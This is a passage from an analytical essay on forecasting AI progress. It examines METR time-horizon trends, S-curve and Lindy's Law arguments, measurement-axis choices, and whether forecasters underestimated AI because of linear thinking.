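where b is the ability of the base model, r is what training it to reason adds, and the two γs are weights. Both b and r follow S-curves over time, and r is zero for models without reasoning. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, gains from more data and larger models were running out when OpenAI's o1-preview introduced trained reasoning in September 2024, and reasoning then kept the horizon rising.

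They proved a theorem about a simplified version that multiplies n S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, every component is growing, and the product grows as e^(nx), where x is time. Growth slows as each component levels off, and the product levels off after the last one does. With three components, the doubling time rises from T to about 1.5T, then to about 3T.

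This expresses the stacked S-curves of Kurzweil and Urban mathematically, but it doesn't reproduce the shortening doubling time in METR's record. The doubling time shortens only if new components arrive along the way or grow faster than the old ones. Ge and colleagues similarly conclude that continued growth depends on another breakthrough as large as reasoning, which can't be predicted from a curve fitted to past horizons.

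The simple S-curve failed less than two weeks after the preprint, when METR estimated the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95 percent interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the low end was well above the implied ceiling. In December 2025, METR had already put Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, also above the ceiling, though the interval extended down to 110 minutes.

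The two-part model's forecast nearly matched METR's seven-month trend until early July 2026, then levelled off. Extended from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that trend reaches only about six hours by July, so actual growth was faster than both forecasts. The 27 hours that METR reported in November came from new tasks and isn't strictly comparable, but it gives no sign that growth is levelling off.

Ge and colleagues had said that both their curves and continued exponential growth were plausible. They warned that they had judged the curves on the same data they used to fit them, that their two-part model had more parameters than METR's, and that their assumption that abilities multiply needed much more testing. Their predicted dates were wrong, but their general point that the data then available could not rule out a plateau still holds.

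### When growth might slow

In May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander used this episode in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* to answer people who dismiss AI forecasts on the grounds that every exponential becomes an S-curve. He agrees that growth eventually slows, but argues that this doesn't show when it will slow, and that forecasters often expect the slowdown too soon. His other examples are official solar power forecasts, which kept predicting that installations would level off, and United Nations projections, which kept showing falling birth rates flattening out. Both errors resemble the trend damping that psychologists found in the laboratory.

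Alexander also gives an example of growth that did stop: the airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, then levelled off at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one. He thinks an engineer and an economist could have predicted this, just as epidemiologists can forecast the end of an epidemic. He wants AI sceptics to explain similarly what will run out and when.

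For people with no such account, he recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. Counting AI's rapid progress from 2019, he gets another seven years, and a 22 percent chance that the trend ends within two. The 22 percent follows from assuming that today is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's life. A trend of age a ends within another s years only if more than a/(a + s) of its life has already passed, and the chance of that is s/(a + s). With a = 7 and s = 2, this is 2/9, or 22 percent. Seven years is the median remaining time, while the mean under this rule is infinite.

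The estimate depends entirely on the assumption that today is a random moment, which requires knowing nothing about what drives the trend. It also depends on which trend one counts. The faster growth since 2024 was about two years old when Alexander wrote, and the same rule gives it an even chance of ending within two more years. Over long periods the rule is not credible for an exponential. It gives a seven-year-old trend a 10 percent chance of lasting another 63 years, which at a seven-month doubling time would be 108 doublings, a factor of more than 10^32.

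Alexander says he doesn't know what the underlying distribution would mean for AI, and he prefers forecasts that model chips, data centres and research directly. His rule is still a useful check on someone who is confident that the bend is coming this year but can't say why. It gives no more support to someone who is confident that exponential progress will last another ten years.

### The choice of axis

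All of this treats the time horizon as the thing to forecast. Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that AI capability has no scale on which equal steps stand for equal amounts, as they do for heat on a thermometer. Without such a scale, the same progress can appear as a straight line or a steep curve, and there is no clear answer as to which is the true shape of "capability".

Lewis plotted the share of METR's tasks that each model completes and got a roughly straight line until 2024 and a steeper one since. The same models' time horizons rise exponentially, with one doubling for every 6 percentage points or so added to the score. He suggests this is because the time a person needs rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. Steady gains in the difficulty a model can handle would then appear as exponential gains in its time horizon.

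Lewis also finds it odd to treat hours as a direct measure of capability. The horizon went from about 5 hours with Opus 4.5 to about 12 with Opus 4.6. Measured in hours, that one update was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. One can reply that employers pay for work by the hour, so a longer horizon may measure usefulness even if it doesn't measure intelligence. Lewis grants some of this, but points out that doing an eight-hour test task is not the same as doing a day's work.

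Equal steps on a logarithmic scale aren't equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises. Leading models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025, which may explain part of the speed-up in those years. It can't explain the later rise from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 for Opus 4.5, which was entirely above that range and amounted to a doubling about every 3.7 months.

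Test scores cause the opposite problem, because they have to flatten as they approach 100 percent. If one model scores 50 percent and the next scores 90, errors fall to a fifth. If the model after that cuts errors to a fifth again, the score rises only 8 points, and progress seems to have nearly stopped on a chart of scores. METR developed the time horizon partly because it has no maximum.

The choice of axis also affects an older argument against exponential progress. In 2017, François Chollet, who later created the ARC reasoning tests, argued that science advances at a roughly constant pace despite exponential growth in people and money, because each discovery is harder than the last. He expected self-improving AI to meet the same resistance. Computing power for training has grown exponentially. In METR's data, that growth has come with nearly linear progress in the logarithm of the time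 horizon, as Chollet described, and exponential progress in the horizon itself, so whether AI fits his argument depends on which is the right measure of capability.

Changing the axis does not change the date when a model passes a given point on it. People who disagree about whether AI progress is exponential can still forecast when a model will first complete half of the tasks that take a person a month, and later check their forecasts.

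## Whether linear thinking explains wrong forecasts about AI

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that most people had expected too little. Claim (c), that people underrate what is coming because they think linearly, would predict this. But a forecast can be too low for several reasons:

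- The forecaster assumes that AI gains the same amount each year when it actually multiplies.
- The forecaster expects exponential growth, but with too long a doubling time.
- The forecaster accepts the trend but doubts that the thing on the chart matters much in practice.
- The forecaster has a reason to expect that growth will soon reach a limit.

The saying applies only to people who add when they should multiply. Showing them the arithmetic should change their minds, as it did for many participants in the Covid-19 experiments. People who doubt the measure of progress or expect growth to reach a limit usually know the arithmetic already.

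### Twenty months of time horizons

In March 2025, the longest time horizon of any AI model was about one hour, up from a few seconds in early 2019. The table shows what three ways of extrapolating from that record would have predicted for November 2026, 20 months later.

| Method | Forecast for November 2026 | When it reaches 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from 2019 | 1.3 hours | 2180s |
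| Doubling every 7 months | 7 hours | December 2027 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 32 hours | October 2026 |

METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours that November. The straight-line forecast rises by about 50 seconds a month and is too low by a factor of 20. Starting the line from GPT-4 in March 2023 raises the forecast only to about 1.8 hours. But a forecast using the seven-month doubling time that METR had just published is also too low, by a factor of nearly four. A forecaster would have had to assume a doubling time of about 4.2 months to get 27 hours. Todd recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth seen since 2024 would last.

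The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks between the two dates. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the human times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, though the effect could be anywhere from no change to a 60 percent cut. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. METR's estimate was for the older tasks, but even a 60 percent cut would reduce 27 hours to about 11, which is still above the seven-month forecast.

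### Exponential forecasts that were too low

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, arranged a forecasting contest on four AI tests. Two of them were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The best scores at the time were 6.9 percent on MATH and 44 percent on MMLU. The forecasters predicted scores of 12.7 and 57.1 percent for June 2022. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that the actual scores were 50.3 and 67.5 percent.

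These forecasters predicted exponential growth and still underestimated progress. They expected MATH scores to grow by roughly 60 percent a year after 2022 and pass 50 percent in 2025, which was three years too late. A linear forecast that added the first year's expected gain of 5.8 points every year would have reached only about 30 percent by 2025.

Cotra's forecast also started from an exponential trend. In January 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for the chance that growth had sped up and gave a median forecast of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Within weeks METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra called the January forecast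 much too conservative and, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to Cotra's January forecast, which she abandoned, than to the one that replaced it. This shows how uncertain the rate of progress is, even for someone who works at METR and understands exponentials. It doesn't prove the January forecast right, because the new tasks are harder, and Cotra had warned that METR might struggle to build tasks long enough to measure such horizons.

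Julian Schrittwieser, whom PPC Land identifies as a member of Anthropic's technical staff, did better with the same method. In September 2025 he predicted that models would work on their own for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. GPT-5's horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes. With a seven-month doubling time, models would have reached eight hours around the end of August 2026. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time for 2025 at about 135 days. At that rate, models would have reached eight hours in April 2026.

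Opus 4.6 passed an eight-hour horizon at 50 percent success in February, earlier than Schrittwieser predicted. But an employee who failed at half of each day's work would not be working independently in any useful sense. Todd dates a three-hour horizon at 80 percent success to April, and in October still thought six hours was a good forecast for the end of the year. By the 80 percent standard, Schrittwieser expected eight hours too soon.

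### One forecaster's two mistakes

Todd's own forecasts are the clearest example of the mistake the saying describes. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd expected 23 percent by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53 percent a year earlier. Both forecasts were higher than most.

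Todd gives two explanations. First, the forecasts were often halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one since, which is a mistake about the rate. Second, Todd hadn't fully appreciated what steady progress on a logarithmic scale implies for test scores. On that scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is the same size as one from 10 to 20 percent, but Todd had been treating it more like one from 10 to 12. Todd was adding instead of multiplying, despite having published an argument for fast AI progress. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards, so we can't tell how much each mistake had mattered.

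The other groups that Todd scored fit the saying less well. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. If trouble with compounding were the main cause, superforecasters should have done better than the public. They may instead have expected a steep trend to weaken, which is often a sensible assumption but was wrong here. Nearly everyone, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on national income or employment.

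The biggest miss was on a kind of problem AI had never solved, so forecasters had no series of past results to extend, in a straight line or otherwise. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open mathematics problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, partly because he doubted that success on hard problems with known answers showed AI was close to having new ideas.

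### Exponential forecasts that were too high

People who extrapolate exponentials have also expected things too soon. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to computers, and that by 2019 keyboards would be rare. Computers did become far more powerful, but people kept typing, and no trend in computing power could have shown whether they would. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu recalls checking the predictions of well-known futurists, including Kurzweil, and finding that both the predictions and the reasoning behind them were generally wrong.

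*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, assumed that growth would be faster than exponential. When GPT-5 came out that August, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that its horizon at 80 percent success was only 25 minutes. Another LessWrong user replied that the scenario's curve showed four hours by the end of the year. Reaching that would have required more than three doublings in under five months, and by Todd's account AI didn't reach even three hours until the following April. The scenario's revenue forecast, however, was too low. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

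The group has since changed its dates in both directions. In December 2025 it adopted a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than before. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged that events were moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They also forecast when AI would be good enough at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

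Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a more advanced system that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at 50 percent. Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. The forecasters calculated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of this had been less than 4 percent. Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

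A linear extrapolation can predict an earlier date than an exponential one if the two track different quantities, as happened with two of the methods behind the November forecast. A linear extrapolation of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, predicted the automated researcher by the end of 2027. An exponential extrapolation of how much faster staff said AI made their work predicted it for mid-2028.

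### Doubts about what the chart measures

Naam thinks the forecasts are still much too high, because tests exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests, into METR-style time horizons and compared these with the horizons implied by OpenAI's and Google's internal data on real tasks. The OpenAI data came from *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's 18 November post on its researchers' use of coding agents, and the Google data came from the documentation of a Gemini 4 model. All the horizons are for 80 percent success.

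| Estimate | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from test scores, same models | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Converted from test scores, leading model on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The leading model's converted horizon was 26.7 hours, so the internal horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The first row is the fairest comparison because it uses the same models on both sides. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, though that is only four months of data from one company.

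The gap is smaller at 50 percent success. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a 50 percent horizon of roughly two hours, about a thirteenth of METR's 27 hours. Results also varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models).

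Critics reply to Naam that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some of the real tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could greatly shorten the 80 percent horizon. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. On a METR-style curve whose 80 percent horizon is a fifth of its 50 percent horizon, this would roughly halve the 80 percent horizon. If 19 percent were impossible, the 80 percent horizon would fall by a factor of about 32, which is nearly the whole gap for OpenAI. But the 50 percent horizon would fall by less than half, so impossible tasks can't explain why it is also so short.

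The more likely explanation is that real work is messier than METR's tasks. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post with the same main title, described a system that could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system can have a long time horizon on METR's tasks but a short one at a company that hasn't defined its tasks clearly.

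Whether or not Naam's argument is right, it doesn't come from a failure to understand exponentials. The introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) credits Naam with predicting the rise of solar power and batteries long before most people expected it. Naam thinks forecasters are extrapolating from the wrong data series.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has similar doubts. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he calls 50 percent success a low bar and points out that there are no data for 95 or 99 percent. If METR's curve kept the same shape at such high success rates, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50 percent would have one of about eight minutes at 99 percent. But both horizons would then double equally fast, so a stricter standard would mean that useful AI arrives later, without showing that progress is slower. Marcus also suspects that the methods behind recent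 gains work best in coding and mathematics. In the earlier *The latest AI scaling graph*, he complained that METR's publicity went well beyond what its technical paper supported.

### Expecting a limit

Marcus also mocks long extrapolations as the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby that doubled its weight in five months and kept doubling at that rate would weigh more than a trillion pounds by its sixteenth birthday. The error is obvious because everyone knows roughly how much adults weigh, but nobody has a similar figure for AI. The example therefore shows that a growth rate alone can't justify a forecast, but not that this particular forecast is wrong.

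Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, gives a reason to expect AI progress to be limited, which is that learning more gets harder the more one knows. The column opens with AI's rise from grade-school mathematics to the Navier–Stokes problem in three years, so Mukunda has clearly noticed the trend. But learning presumably got harder over those three years too, and progress continued because companies kept adding computing power and finding better methods. A forecast based on this argument would need an estimate of when the growing difficulty will outweigh those additions, which the University of Pennsylvania researchers tried to make with their S-curves.

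Some sceptics would have made better forecasts by assuming linear growth. Luu checked the predictions of Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry who expected Meta to decline. In November 2024, Zitron called it "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology companies no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $165 billion in 2024. Another $30 billion increase would have brought it to $195 billion in 2025, and the actual figure was $201 billion.

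### What the public expects

Two surveys from 2026 found large differences in what people expect from AI, but neither shows whether linear thinking causes them. In *The AI expectations gap*, Anthropic reported that 91 percent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about how fast it would improve, so ignorance of present AI is unlikely to explain the gap.

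Linear thinking would produce this pattern, but other explanations fit equally well. A member of the public may expect exponential growth at a slower rate, or doubt that passing tests leads to discoveries. Anthropic's employees see unreleased models, chose to work at an AI company, and have a financial interest in its success. Respondents said whether they thought something would happen by a certain year, and we can't tell from a "no" what curve, if any, the person had in mind.

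The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about a more demanding milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming that it comes this century. These dates are far later than the AI Futures Project's, but they don't imply linear thinking. Someone extending time horizons linearly would not expect even a 27-hour horizon until the 2180s. The milestone's date also depends on the last occupation in which AI reaches that level, so a respondent could accept METR's trend for software and still answer 2050.

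A direct test would measure exponential growth bias and AI forecasts in the same people, which neither the Covid-19 studies nor the two AI surveys did. People could continue a series of numbers, as participants did in Leiden, then forecast AI progress and say what doubling time they expected. If linear thinking were responsible, those who underestimated the series most would also forecast the least AI progress. Researchers would have to compare people with equal knowledge of AI, because knowledge was hard to separate from the bias in the Covid-19 studies. They could also teach half the participants to count in doublings and see whether their AI forecasts rose.

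### Answering a doubter

Without such a test, a low forecast is poor evidence that the forecaster can't understand exponentials. Even a forecaster who has the bias may have good reasons for the forecast. Naam claims that AI completes much shorter tasks in real workplaces. Whether that is true doesn't depend on Naam's intuitions about compound interest, so the way to answer it is with better workplace data, not by replying that humans don't understand exponentials.

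But a doubter who gives no limit or date for the trend hasn't rebutted forecasts based on it. Growth will slow eventually, as Scott Alexander grants, but that was just as true in March 2025, when the longest horizon was one hour. The University of Pennsylvania researchers did specify a ceiling, so their simple S-curve could be tested, and a new model soon proved it wrong.
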